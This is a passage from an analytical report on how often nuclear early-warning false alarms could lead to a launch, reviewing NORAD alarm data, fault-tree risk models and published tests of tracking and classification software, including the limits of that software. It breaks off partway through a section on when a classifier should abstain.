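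Finally, Bayes' rule takes the likelihoods as fixed, but an adversary can change them. Japanese planners deliberately kept the carriers silent and sent misleading radio traffic. An attacker who knows that a classifier relies on brightness and burn time can build a missile that looks like something else. The relevant detection rate is then the rate against the attacker's best disguise, not the 99 per cent that the developers measured on test launches. If the attacker can also blind a radar without anyone noticing, a quiet screen is less reassuring, because it is almost as likely during an attack as in peacetime. An enemy or third party who wants to provoke a false alarm can try to produce whatever combination of reports the software treats as conclusive.

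## Models of how often a false alarm could lead to a nuclear launch

No nuclear-armed country has ever suffered a nuclear attack, but there have been false alarms, and NORAD released figures on its false alarms for a few years. A naval officer and two groups of academics have used those figures to estimate how often a false alarm might lead to a nuclear launch. Their models all start from the procedure American officers use to pass a warning up to the president.

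### The three conferences

In her 1985 master's thesis, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, US Navy lieutenant Barbara Marsh describes the three-stage procedure used in the mid-1980s. Each stage involved more senior people than the last.

The missile display conference is the first stage in evaluating a possible launch. Duty officers at any of four command posts can call one when a sensor indicates a possible launch. They ask the sensor site whether its own display shows the same thing. Specialists at NORAD's mountain headquarters check whether the object is a known satellite, whether the sun is unusually active, and whether intelligence analysts expect a missile test. Almost all alarms are resolved at this stage.

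If the sensor site confirms the launch, NORAD's commander calls a threat assessment conference, which brings in the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other senior officers. They can order precautions, such as getting bombers ready to take off. The commander also states whether confidence in the warning is high or low. In peacetime, high confidence requires two kinds of sensor to agree. The last stage is the missile attack conference, in which the president decides whether to launch. Marsh wrote that nobody had ever called a missile attack conference. Nearly thirty years later, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, knew of none in the United States.

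Early warning systems require less sensor evidence of an attack in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues quote Blair's account that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive indications from any two of the three justified high confidence. If intelligence already pointed towards war, a false alarm from one sensor was enough for high confidence. Tension is a good reason to raise the prior probability of an attack, but under this rule it could replace the second sensor. Russian practice seems to loosen similarly. In a crisis, officers can send the "missile attack" signal on radar data alone, although they may then track the objects for longer and apply stricter criteria.

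### Counting the alarms

NORAD's figures for 1977 to 1983, as Marsh reports them, distinguish three kinds of conference:

| Year | Routine conferences | Display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
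| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |
| Total | 17,796 | 999 | 6 |

Writers on nuclear risk often cite a much larger number, 20,784 false indications of missile attack on the United States from 1977 through 1984. According to *Let's go No-LOW*, the figure comes from the Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group, which added that more than 5 per cent were serious enough to need a second look. The figure is almost certainly the total of the routine conferences through 1983 plus those in 1984. That would put 1984 at 2,988, in line with the years before it. The 999 display conferences on possible threats equal 5.6 per cent of the routine total up to 1983, which is consistent with the Center's "more than 5 per cent".

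"False indications of missile attack" is a misleading description if it includes routine conferences, which NORAD called for such things as changes to a sensor's position or configuration. Marsh leaves these conferences out of her analysis. About 1,000 events in seven years needed someone to work out whether they were a threat, and six of those went to the second stage.

The number of display conferences rose sixfold in those years, which alarmed several analysts at the time. Marsh attributes the rise to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and a change in the Joint Chiefs' criteria for calling a conference. She does not say how much each contributed. Her explanation suggests that better detection software may not mean fewer alarms, because a more sensitive system also picks up more harmless events.

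There is also some doubt about what caused the six threat assessment conferences. Marsh writes that in every case the sensor site's display showed no sign of a launch, which suggests that the fault lay in NORAD's own equipment. That cannot be right for all six, because documents since published by the National Security Archive show that officers called one conference, on 3 October 1979, after a radar in Oregon misidentified a space object as a submarine-launched missile.

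### How long until two false alarms coincide

Marsh mainly asks how much safety a second sensor adds. She calls a launch on evidence from one kind of sensor "launch on warning" and a launch that waits for evidence from two kinds "launch under attack". Barrett and colleagues use the same terms. Both are launch on warning in the ordinary sense, so "one-sensor launch" and "two-sensor launch" are clearer names. According to *Let's go No-LOW*, Russian military experts commonly take "launch under attack" to mean a strike that follows confirmed nuclear explosions.

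For launch based on a single sensor, Marsh uses a rate of one threat assessment conference a year, from six conferences in six years. Her table covers seven years, so the rate should be 0.86 a year. If the president launched after every conference, the expected wait for an accidental nuclear war would be about a year. She calls this wait a lower bound because an alarm would have to last long enough, without confirmation, to convince a president.

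For two-sensor launch, two false alarms have to overlap for at least three minutes, the least time she thinks it takes to carry out a launch order. She assumes that false alarms arrive at random, independently of one another, at an average rate λ of one a year. The probability that the next one arrives within k minutes is then

P = 1 − exp(−λk) ≈ λk

For an intercontinental missile, k is 27 minutes, so this is 27 divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, or 0.000051. She inverts that to get an expected wait of 19,467 years. For a submarine-launched missile, k is 9 minutes and the expected wait is 58,400 years.

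Marsh concludes that the United States will "probably never" launch by accident if it insists on two sensors, but her calculation covers only false alarms that coincide by chance. If 1 in 100 of her yearly false alarms came from a fault that made both sensors appear to report an attack, the wait for an accidental launch would be 100 years instead of 19,467. Such a fault occurred in November 1979, when NORAD mistakenly loaded a training tape that simulated both the attack and the confirming data. Marsh's account suggests that phoning the sensor site was a better safeguard than the second sensor, because the people there were looking at data that had not passed through NORAD's computers.

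### Alarms that outlast the decision time

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, asked how often an alarm would still be unexplained when the time to respond ran out. They were worried about new missiles with short flight times. In their model of the warning and launch sequence, a country had almost no time to tell a false alarm from an attack unless it was prepared to launch on warning. They thought both superpowers believed they would have to adopt that policy in a serious crisis. If they did, NORAD's data implied about a 50 per cent chance of an alarm severe enough to trigger an attack during a lengthy crisis.

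Barrett and colleagues later built the same idea into their own model. If an alarm takes y minutes to resolve on average, and the decision time is w minutes, the chance that it is still unresolved at the deadline is

P(unresolved) = exp(−w/y)

Modest assumptions are enough to produce a figure like 50 per cent. At the 1983 rate of 255 display conferences a year, a 30-day crisis would produce about 21. If one alarm in 30 outlasted the decision time, the expected number of unresolved alarms would be 0.7, and the chance of at least one would be 50 per cent. This formula gives one in 30 when the mean resolution time is 3.5 minutes and the decision time is 12 minutes.

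Marsh had already objected to an earlier version of this work by two of the three authors. She wrote that they counted display conferences as false alarms and assumed that an unresolved alarm would lead automatically to retaliation, when people judge the data at every stage. She is right about the second point, since even an alarm severe enough to trigger an attack may not lead to one. Her first objection is weaker. Display conferences are a poor measure of danger in peacetime, but in a crisis, if Blair's account of NORAD's rule is correct, one sensor's unexplained report could be treated as good evidence of attack.

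### The Barrett model

Barrett and colleagues combined both kinds of danger in a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of events that could cause it. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of conditions that must all hold, and adds the rates of events when any one of them is enough. Hellman notes in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that engineers in nuclear power and spaceflight use such methods for catastrophes that have not yet occurred, though he sees significant challenges in applying them to nuclear deterrence.

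At the top of this tree is a launch by the United States or Russia in response to a false alarm. In calm times, the main route is that a false alarm reaches a threat assessment conference, officers promote that to an attack conference, and the leader decides to launch. A crisis adds a second route, because a display conference that outlasts the decision time then counts as a threat assessment conference. The tree also includes a nuclear terrorist attack that one country mistakes for an attack by the other.

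Barrett and colleagues drew each input from a range instead of choosing one best value, and repeated the calculation 10,000 times. For display conferences, they drew one of the seven yearly counts, from 43 to 255, with equal probability. For threat assessments, they used zero with a probability of 4/7 and two with a probability of 3/7, again to match the record. They put the annual chance of a US–Russian crisis between 0 and 6 per cent, most likely 2 per cent, based on one Cuban missile crisis in about 50 years. They assumed that a crisis would last 13 to 30 days and that the mean time to resolve a display conference was between 1 and 6 minutes. They had no comparable counts for Russia, so they used the American counts for both countries.

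The decision times came from Wallace and colleagues. If a missile is launched from a nearby submarine, Russian leaders have at most one minute to decide, and most likely no time at all. American leaders have up to 2.5 minutes if they wait for warnings from two sensors and up to 5.5 minutes if they act on a warning from one. Barrett and colleagues assume that both countries wait for two sensors in calm times and act on one in a crisis.

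The mean estimate of the annual probability of a launch on a false alarm is 0.02, or one launch every 50 years. The median is 0.009, or about one every 110 years. The mean is higher because a minority of the runs gave very high values. The 90 per cent interval runs from 0.0002 to 0.07, so its upper end is 350 times its lower end.

About half of the mean comes from calm periods. Many analysts think no leader would believe a warning of nuclear attack during a calm period, and Barrett and colleagues ran a second version of the model that assumes this. The mean fell to 0.01 and the median to 0.003. Terrorism contributed little in either version. In the main version, the median rate of false warnings serious enough to prompt an attack conference was 0.01 a year from ordinary false alarms and 0.0006 from terrorist attacks.

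These figures come from the June 2013 preprint. Barrett and colleagues say there that the published article "differs significantly", with many model details moved to a separate supplement. The article's *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) gives the same decision times, resolution times and launch probabilities as the preprint. The published abstract describes the same method, which combines fault trees with randomly arriving alarms.

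### More time, or fewer hours on alert

Barrett and colleagues used the model to test two ways of reducing the risk. In one, a country keeps its missile submarines so far from the other's coast that their missiles would take as long to arrive as land-based ones. American and Russian submarine missiles have the range for this. In the other, which the Russian arms researcher Pavel Podvig proposed, a country secretly takes its forces off alert for part of the time. The results are median annual probabilities:

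| Measure | Launch possible in calm and crisis | Launch possible only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| One country moves its submarines away | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Both move their submarines away | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| One country lowers its alert half the time | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Both lower their alert half the time | 0.005 | 0.001 |

Moving both countries' submarines cuts the median by two-thirds in the main version of the model and by nine-tenths in the version where false alarms are dangerous only during crises. In the model, the move only gives leaders more time, and does not change how many alarms occur or how quickly staff resolve them. Barrett and colleagues assume that a country off alert cannot launch on a false alarm, so spending half the time off alert removes roughly half the risk.

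Both measures have drawbacks that the model leaves out. A country could promise to keep its submarines away, then break that promise and launch a surprise attack. The other side would need a way to check where the submarines were that didn't also let it hunt them. Part-time alert works only while the enemy can't tell which forces are off alert, because an enemy that could tell would know when to strike. Barrett and colleagues therefore want more analysis of how the measures affect other risks, including deliberate war, before anyone recommends them.

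### Where AI would enter the models

None of these researchers modelled AI, but an invented example using the formula for unresolved alarms shows where it could matter. In this example, a crisis produces 8 alarms, the decision time w is 6 minutes, and staff take an average of y = 2 minutes to resolve an alarm. The chance that any one alarm outlasts the decision time is exp(−3), or 5 per cent, so on average about 0.4 of the 8 remain unresolved. If software that fuses and classifies sensor data halves y to 1 minute, the average drops to 0.02. If w then also halves, to 3 minutes, the average returns to 0.4.

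In this model, w and y matter only through their ratio. Faster software therefore helps a great deal if the decision time stays the same, but not at all if the decision time shrinks in proportion. The decision time could shrink because an opponent deploys faster or closer weapons, or because military planners use the minutes saved for something else. The number of alarms matters less. If more sensitive detection doubled the alarms to 16, cutting y from 2 minutes to about 1.6 would make up for it.

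However, the formula probably overstates how much the software helps. It assumes that resolution times follow an exponential distribution, which means that an alarm that has lasted five minutes is just as likely to be resolved in the next minute as one that has just begun. Barrett and colleagues say that this assumption rests mainly on mathematical convenience and should be tested against data. In practice, some alarms are much harder to resolve than others. Suppose nine in ten take an average of 1 minute and the rest take an average of 11, so that the overall mean is still 2. Of the 8 alarms, about 0.48 would then outlast a 6-minute deadline. If software resolved all the easy alarms instantly, the mean would fall to 1.1 minutes and the formula would predict 0.03 unresolved alarms. The true figure would be 0.46, because nearly all the alarms that outlast the deadline are hard ones, which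 the software would not resolve any faster.

A rare or unfamiliar event is likely to be hard for the software too. In *Prove It Before You Use It*, Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023) point out that developers train the software on simulations that depend on intelligence about other countries' missiles, and this intelligence may be wrong. A model trained too closely on known Russian and Chinese missiles might misclassify a new North Korean one. They also worry that operators will overestimate the software's accuracy because it will correctly report "no attack" day after day.

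In the models, "resolved" always means that someone has correctly identified a false alarm, but software could also quickly misclassify one as an attack. That would shorten the average conference and make officers more inclined to promote the alarm. In the fault tree, such errors would raise the probabilities of promotion and launch, the two inputs that nobody can measure. A single program that processed both satellite and radar data would also be a new source of the shared errors that Marsh's figure of 19,467 years leaves out.

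All three models keep a person between the warning and the launch. Marsh describes an earlier model, by Bernard Bereanu, that did not. Bereanu treated the American and Soviet warning and launch systems as a single interlocked system in which an alarm on one side would set off launches on both, and he expected computers to take over more of the decisions. Marsh dismissed this model because the computers that handled warnings did not control the missiles, and a person had to make a decision before any launch. That is still the best argument against treating a false alarm rate as an accident rate, but it depends on people being able to reject the computer's warning.

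### How much the estimates can bear

The conference counts were already thirty years old when Barrett and colleagues used them, and they are now more than forty. NORAD has not released false alarm rates since the mid-1980s, and it has replaced sensors and computers since then. It had already changed its procedures by the time Marsh wrote. Under the newer rules, its commander would stop and look for an internal fault if the sensor site could not confirm a launch, so some of the six threat assessment conferences would probably not have been called. None were called in the last three years of the record, but Barrett and colleagues still use a rate of two a year in three-sevenths of their runs.

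They also describe a threat assessment conference as one in which a second kind of sensor has confirmed the first, a standard known as dual phenomenology. By Marsh's account, none of the six met that standard. The model may therefore count errors in a single system as if a second kind of sensor had confirmed them, which would make its estimate of the calm-period risk too high.

Officers in the United States had never promoted a threat assessment to an attack conference, so Barrett and colleagues estimated the chance of promotion with a standard formula for events that have not occurred in n opportunities, which gives a mean of 1/(n + 2). With 60 past conferences and no promotions, the estimate is 1.6 per cent. With only 30, it is 3.1 per cent. Halving the number of conferences therefore nearly doubles the estimated chance that each one is promoted, and the overall risk estimate changes little.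 Barrett and colleagues noticed that lower alarm rates reduced the estimated risk by less than one would expect, and gave this as the main reason. The model is therefore a bad tool for judging whether software that reduces false alarms would also reduce the risk of a launch, at least in calm periods.

Barrett and colleagues also assume that the alarms are independent of one another and of everything else. They treat a crisis as an outside event that lasts a few weeks and is unaffected by what the warning systems report. But one country's response to a false alarm could deepen the crisis and cause the next alarm on the other side. Terrorists might also time an attack to coincide with a crisis, whereas the model treats the timing as random. Effects like these would make the estimate too low, as would all the routes to war missing from the tree.

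The largest guess is how likely leaders would be to launch. Barrett and colleagues had no cases from a crisis, so they treated every launch probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which gives an average 50 per cent chance that a president in an attack conference would launch. For calm periods they had one case, the Norwegian rocket that alarmed Russia in 1995 but did not lead to a launch, and the same formula for events that have never happened gives one in three. Every route in the tree includes this decision, so if leaders are a hundred times less likely to launch than assumed, the mean falls from 0.02 to 0.0002.

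The historical record cannot settle how likely a false alarm is to cause a nuclear war. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without such a war is reason to reject, with 95 per cent confidence, an annual probability above 0.08. The record is consistent with their own mean estimate of 0.02, which implies a 47 per cent chance of 37 years without such a war, but it is also consistent with an estimate a thousand times smaller. Hellman's earlier estimate of about 1 per cent a year is close to their median, but this agreement is weak evidence because he was estimating the risk of nuclear war from all causes and part of Barrett and colleagues' model comes from his work. RAND, the American research organisation, found that the US government does not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing this risk.

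The absolute numbers are therefore very unreliable. Comparisons between policies are more reliable, because a mistake about, say, how willing presidents are to launch affects both sides of the comparison. Longer decision times would reduce the risk of a mistaken launch in all but unusual circumstances.

### Would the missiles survive?

The danger of launching on a false alarm exists only because governments want the option to launch before the warheads arrive. In *Launch Under Attack*, published by War on the Rocks, Natalie Montoya and Scott Kemp of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ask what the United States would lose by giving up that option. They simulated four Russian attacks on the 400 American missile silos, using one, two or three warheads per silo, or every ballistic missile Russia has deployed. They ran each simulation 10,000 times and made the attacks unrealistically effective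 by assuming that no launch failed and no warhead was destroyed by the explosion of another. The number of missiles that survived was 205, give or take 9, in the smallest attack and 102 in the largest.

They then compared the surviving missiles with the targets. By their count, 300 of the 400 missiles would be aimed at Russia's silos and its missile, bomber and submarine bases, leaving 100 for everything else. After an all-out Russian attack, the silos would be empty and the bases no longer worth hitting. The United States would then have 102 missiles for the remaining targets, to which it had originally assigned 100, plus about 1,000 warheads on submarines.

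This works well for the all-out attack, which uses nearly 1,400 Russian warheads, but less well for the smallest attack, in which Russia fires 400 and keeps the rest. In the smallest attack, more American missiles survive, but many Russian missiles also remain as targets. The simulation also models silos, so it cannot show whether anyone would be left to give the launch order or whether the order would get through.

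Montoya and Kemp also argue that the United States will retaliate against a real attack whether it launches before or after the explosions. They conclude that prompt launch makes a decision to use nuclear weapons more likely only when the alarm is false.

That argument is persuasive as long as retaliation is certain. If a first strike might kill the leadership or cut its communications, prompt launch makes retaliation more likely when the attack is real, which may make an attacker more cautious. Defenders of the policy rely on this. Marsh, who opposed one-sensor launch, thought that waiting for two sensors made accidents very unlikely while keeping a strong deterrent, and that good warning systems on both sides gave each less reason to attack. Montoya and Kemp report two other defenses. Successive administrations have said, in five Nuclear Posture Reviews, that the missiles are not on "hair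 trigger" alert and that rigorous safeguards prevent a mistaken launch. Other defenders argue that new technology could make submarines easier to find, which would make the silos more important.

Montoya and Kemp answer that procedures cannot remove errors that affect several safeguards at once, and that a president could restore prompt launch if submarines became vulnerable. The first answer is strong. The second is weaker, because restoring prompt launch during a crisis would send an alarming signal. But the Biden administration's 2022 review considerably weakens the case for prompt launch. The administration kept the option while saying that the United States does not rely on it and that its forces are postured to withstand an initial attack.

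Barrett and colleagues' estimate gives a rough idea of how many attacks prompt launch must deter to be justified. Every launch in their model happens before any warhead lands, so the whole risk would disappear if both countries agreed to wait until one did. If a mistaken launch is as bad as a deliberate attack, then at the median estimate prompt launch has to prevent one deliberate attack every 110 years. At the low end of their range, it has to prevent only one every 5,000 years. A defender of prompt launch who trusts the safeguards will choose a figure near the low end, and the public record doesn't rule it out.

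Falcone and colleagues favour a compromise, "decide under attack", which they credit to James Winnefeld, a retired admiral and former commander of NORAD. On receiving a warning, the president could order a delayed strike. The forces would carry it out even if he were killed or cut off, and he could cancel it if the alarm proved false. This increases w in the resolution formula from a few minutes to the length of the delay. With an hour's delay, fewer than 1 alarm in 20,000 would remain unresolved, even if staff took 6 minutes on average to resolve one. The cancellation is the weak point because, as Falcone and colleagues concede, an enemy might fake an attack convincingly across several systems, wait for the president to give the order, and then cut his communications before he could cancel it.

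## Tests of software that tracks and classifies targets from partial or late data

In the models of accidental launch, much depends on how long it takes to resolve an alarm. Software can shorten that time only if it works on brief, interrupted or late data. Engineers can't test this on real nuclear attacks, so the published tests use simulated glide vehicles, air combat, ships and drones. These tests measure fairly well how performance falls as data go missing, but they are poor evidence of how often the software would raise a false alarm in service.

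### How a filter follows an object

Most tracking software predicts and corrects an object's path with some form of Kalman filter, which stores an estimate of the object's position and velocity along with a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. If x is the estimate, P its uncertainty and Δt the time since the last report, the prediction step is

x_predicted = F(Δt) × x

P_predicted = F(Δt) × P × F(Δt)ᵀ + Q(Δt)

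The matrix F moves the position forward by the velocity times Δt. Q is extra uncertainty the designer adds for movements the model leaves out.

The size of the correction depends on whether the prediction or the sensor has the smaller typical error. For a position along a single line, the filter moves the estimate towards the report by the fraction

K = (prediction error)² / ((prediction error)² + (sensor error)²)

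If the prediction is typically off by 300 metres and the radar by 100, K is 0.9. When the radar places the object 200 metres north of the prediction, the new estimate is therefore 180 metres north of it. This estimate is typically off by about 95 metres, less than the prediction or the radar alone. If the radar is typically off by 900 metres, K drops to 0.1 and the new estimate stays close to the prediction. *UAV-Based Intelligent Traffic Surveillance System* (2025) describes a program that follows road traffic from a drone and uses the same prediction step to keep a vehicle's track going when observations are missing.

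### What a gap does to a track

During a gap, the filter can only predict. This works well for a coasting warhead. If the velocity estimate is wrong by 10 metres per second, the position error grows by 600 metres a minute. An object that can steer is much harder to predict. If it turns with an acceleration a that the model leaves out, the position error after t seconds is

error = ½ × a × t²

The table uses an acceleration of 20 m/s², about twice that of gravity.

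| Length of gap | Coasting warhead, velocity wrong by 10 m/s | Glide vehicle, unknown manoeuvre of 20 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.1 km | 1 km |
| 30 seconds | 0.3 km | 9 km |
| 60 seconds | 0.6 km | 36 km |

Designers can raise Q, the process noise, to allow for manoeuvres. But Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *A Fast Time-Adaptive Data Association Method for Multi-Target Tracking* that the variance caused by an unmodelled acceleration grows with the fourth power of the gap between measurements. They argue that a fixed Q cannot fully compensate for this when the gaps vary a lot.

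The mismatch also affects how the software assigns reports to tracks. It usually draws a boundary, called a gate, around the predicted position and considers only reports inside it. In two dimensions, a gate that should catch 99 per cent of genuine reports has a radius of about three times the typical error. If the filter's estimate of that error is 1 km, the radius is 3 km, and a glide vehicle turning at 20 m/s² leaves the gate after about 17 seconds. Its next report then falls outside, and the software may start a second track for the same vehicle, with the same effect as Strategic Command's "double release" error.

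A wider gate catches the vehicle again, but it also lets in false reports and reports of other objects. Wang and colleagues tested a gate that widens with the time since the last sighting. They simulated 15 ships crossing the western Pacific for 24 hours, watched by low-orbit satellites that also picked up random false detections. With 100 satellites, the wider gate raised the share of ships that the software tracked correctly from 60 to 93 per cent. With 64, the share rose from 60 to 73 per cent. With 225, the gaps between sightings were short and the average position error hardly changed.

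In the 64-satellite test, a simpler program that assigned each report to exactly one track had an average error of 3,992 metres. The raw measurements were off by only 2,714 metres, so linking reports wrongly was worse than not linking them. A program that divided each report among several possible tracks, and also used the widening gate, reduced the error to 2,109 metres. These figures don't apply to missiles, which are far harder to follow than ships on straight courses. But missile tracking will also face the problem of linking reports correctly, because the Pentagon's planned low-orbit satellites will likewise see each target only briefly.

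### Putting late reports in their place

Suppose a radar measures an object at second 20, but the report arrives at second 26, after the software has used five newer reports. *Target Tracking via LiDAR-RADAR Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Racing* (2025) describes a simple remedy, developed for racing cars. The software saves a snapshot of its estimates after every update, along with the measurements it used. When the late report arrives, the software goes back to the last snapshot before second 20, adds the report, and processes the five newer ones again. The resulting track is the same as if the report had arrived on time. This takes extra memory and computation, and the software cannot use a report older than its oldest snapshot.

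*Continuous-discrete multiple target tracking with out-of-sequence measurements* (2021) avoids the replay. Its method uses the present estimate to calculate where each object was at the time on the late report, then updates the tracks with that report. It also allows for an object that was present then but has no existing track, which could matter if one sensor briefly detected something that every other sensor missed.

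Later data can also improve estimates of a target's path during an earlier gap in measurements. *Two-Filter Adaptive Gaussian Mixture Smoothing for Nonlinear Systems* (2026) combines a filter that runs forwards through 72 hours of orbit tracking with one that runs backwards. This improved the estimates throughout, most of all in the gaps between measurements. After a ground radar detects a warhead, early warning software could use this method to reconstruct the warhead's path in the minutes between burnout and detection. That might help establish where the missile came from or whether it had manoeuvred. The method would not improve the estimate of the warhead's current position, because the forward filter has already used all the available data.

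All these methods correct the track but don't update the verdict. On Blair's timeline, the warning teams must state their confidence by minute 4. If a report from minute 3 arrives at minute 6 and invalidates their verdict, the software can correct the track within a fraction of a second, but someone still has to notice the problem and tell everyone who received the verdict.

### Tracking simulated glide vehicles

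A glide vehicle may glide steadily, skip up and down along the upper atmosphere, or swerve to avoid a defence. No single model of motion fits all three, so tracking software often runs several side by side and gives the most weight to those that best predicted the latest reports. Adding more models can make the estimate less accurate, because the ones that fit badly still affect it.

In *A Hierarchical Adaptive Moment Matching Multiple Model Tracking Method*, Shao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), who work at Xidian University and in a unit of the Chinese military, tested a program that runs only a few models at a time. It drops any model that keeps fitting badly, generates new ones close to the best current fit, and gives less weight to reports that look like outliers. The researchers simulated a radar with a 600 km range that reports ten times a second. They compared their program with a standard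 one that runs 25 models at once, using 200 simulated runs for each. The table gives the average position error in metres, with the new program first and the standard one second.

| Conditions | Steady glide | Skipping glide | Evasive manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sensor noise | 137 / 162 | 113 / 132 | 158 / 186 |
| 1 report in 10 has about three times the usual error | 216 / 272 | 178 / 220 | 250 / 310 |
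| 1 report in 100 has ten times the usual error | 227 / 283 | 187 / 230 | 260 / 323 |
| Reports slow from ten to two a second | 167 / 195 | 157 / 182 | 212 / 247 |

Occasional bad reports did more harm than a much lower reporting rate. One very bad report in a hundred raised the new program's error by about 65 per cent on every trajectory, while cutting the reporting rate by four-fifths partway through the run raised the error by between 22 and 39 per cent. The new program needed 0.02 seconds per update on a desktop computer, and the standard one needed 0.10 seconds, slightly longer than the interval between reports.

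These are good results for a vehicle in continuous view, but the longest interval in the test was half a second. In that time, even a manoeuvre of 20 m/s² moves the vehicle only 2.5 metres off its predicted path. Shao and colleagues leave missed detections to future research. On the steady glide, the new program's estimate of acceleration was off by about 10 m/s² on average. If the radar stopped reporting for a minute and that error stayed constant, the predicted position would be wrong by about 18 km.

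### Naming a target after one second

A track shows where an object is going. Early classification uses only the first part of the track to identify the object. *Advanced Prediction of Hypersonic Missile Trajectories with CNN-LSTM-GRU Architectures* (2025) describes earlier work by Bartusiak and colleagues, who used machine learning to tell glide vehicles from ballistic re-entry vehicles by segments of their trajectories. According to the paper, the main limitation is the need for more and more data after lift-off.

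A more recent system, described in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj, 2026), is designed to help a fighter pilot identify an approaching object and gives an answer after every second. India's Aeronautical Development Agency funded and advised the work. The system chooses among eight types: air-to-air missile, bomber, airliner, civilian helicopter, military helicopter, fighter, small civilian aircraft and small drone. For each type, the researchers simulated 500 flights of 20 seconds and divided each flight into one-second pieces of 50 readings.

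Three classifiers examine each piece using the target's altitude, velocity, acceleration, turn rate and radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects radar. Two use summary statistics such as the mean and range of each quantity, and the third processes the readings in sequence. On their own, they identified the correct type 81, 76 and 74 per cent of the time.

The system then combines the classifiers' answers using Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets a classifier assign belief to a group of possible answers as well as to a single one. For example, it can put part of its belief on "bomber or airliner" without dividing it between the two, and part on "unknown", which covers all eight types.

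1. The system multiplies each classifier's probabilities by that classifier's accuracy and puts the rest on "unknown". The classifier that is right 81 per cent of the time always leaves 0.19 there.
2. If a classifier can barely separate two types that the designers have listed as similar, the system moves most of the belief to the pair. With 0.40 on "bomber" and 0.35 on "airliner", it moves 0.70 to "bomber or airliner" and leaves only 0.05 on the two separate answers.
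3. It combines the three sets of beliefs with one another, and then with the result from the second before.

The listed pairs are bomber and airliner, and civilian and military helicopter.

### When classifiers contradict each other

To combine the outputs of two classifiers, the software multiplies each belief from the first by each belief from the second and assigns the product to whatever the two answers have in common. The product of "bomber" and "unknown" goes to "bomber", because "unknown" includes that possibility. "Bomber" and "airliner" don't overlap, so their product counts as conflict, and combination rules differ in how they treat conflict.

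Suppose one classifier gives 0.9 to "bomber" and 0.1 to "unknown", while another gives 0.9 to "airliner" and 0.1 to "unknown". Multiplying these values gives 0.09 for "bomber", 0.09 for "airliner", 0.01 for "unknown" and 0.81 for conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales the remaining 0.19 up to 1. Yager's rule moves the conflict to "unknown". The rule that Bhutia and colleagues propose moves it to the pair "bomber or airliner".

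| Answer | Dempster's rule | Yager's rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomber | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Airliner | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Bomber or airliner | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Unknown | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.01 |

Dempster's result divides belief about evenly between two candidates and leaves only 5 per cent for the possibility that both classifiers are wrong. That is too little, because their flat contradiction is a reason to doubt them both. The rule can give worse results. If one classifier gives 0.99 to "fighter" and 0.01 to "drone", and the other gives 0.99 to "airliner" and 0.01 to "drone", Dempster's rule returns "drone" with complete certainty, because it is the only class that both consider possible. Yager's rule avoids this, but Bhutia and colleagues object that "unknown" gives a pilot nothing to act on.

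Their own rule is a sensible compromise for confusions that somebody foresaw. For any other contradiction, it becomes the same as Dempster's rule. If one classifier reports a bomber and the other a missile, the system again returns 0.47 for each and almost nothing for "unknown". An unfamiliar weapon seems likely to cause this kind of unforeseen disagreement.

### What the 88 per cent measures

The full system classified 88 per cent of the one-second pieces correctly, compared with 85 per cent when Dempster's rule was used for the combining step. The number of misclassified bomber pieces fell from 475 to 251, out of about 2,000. More than 95 per cent of missiles and small drones had the right label from the first second onwards, as did more than 75 per cent of bombers, fighters, civilian helicopters and small civilian aircraft. Labels for airliners and military helicopters took two to ten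 seconds to settle.

However, the scoring counts "bomber or airliner" as correct for both a bomber and an airliner. Some of the 88 per cent may be these vaguer answers, which are harder to get wrong. Telling bombers from airliners is what an air defence officer most needs, although a vague answer is often the right one. A fairer test would report both how often the software named a single type and how often it was right when it did.

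Some of the simulated aircraft also have unrealistic speeds. Bhutia and colleagues limit airliners and bombers to between 75 and 105 metres per second, which for an airliner is about landing speed. *A Survey on Detection, Tracking, and Classification of Aerial Threats* (Khawaja, Ezuma and colleagues, 2022) gives top speeds of 283 metres per second for a jet airliner and 93 for a helicopter, but the simulated military helicopters reach 250. A real airliner cruising at 240 metres per second would therefore be far outside the range that the classifiers learned for airliners but well inside the range for fighters. Speed is only one of the inputs, and nobody has published what the system would do with such a flight. But the mismatch shows how a training set can introduce a distribution shift even when no enemy has tried to cause one.

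Bhutia and colleagues tested the system on noisy data by adding random errors to the inputs. Accuracy in classifying type stayed above 85 per cent with moderate noise and dropped to 73 per cent at the highest level tested. These errors were independent from one input to the next, so they partly cancelled out. A miscalibrated radar or a jammer can shift every reading in the same direction for minutes, and such errors are harder to detect and do not average out.

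The system can also become more confident than its accuracy justifies. If all three classifiers are certain of the same answer, and it is not one of the listed pairs, the belief left on "unknown" is 0.19 × 0.24 × 0.26, or about 1.2 per cent, after one second and 0.01 per cent after two. The system would then be 99.99 per cent confident, although it is wrong about one time in eight. Real classifiers are rarely certain, so belief in the answer usually grows more slowly, but for the same reason. Bhutia and colleagues present the rising confidence as a strength, but their rule treats each second as independent evidence, even though a target that resembles a bomber in one second will usually resemble one in the next.

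### When to give no verdict

Abstention is a classifier's answer that the evidence does not allow a verdict, and it has a price, since somebody must then wait or investigate. Let p be the probability of an attack and L_abstain the loss from giving no verdict, which for simplicity is the same whether or not the attack is real. Abstaining is the best choice when

L_abstain < p × L_miss and L_abstain < (1 − p) × L_false

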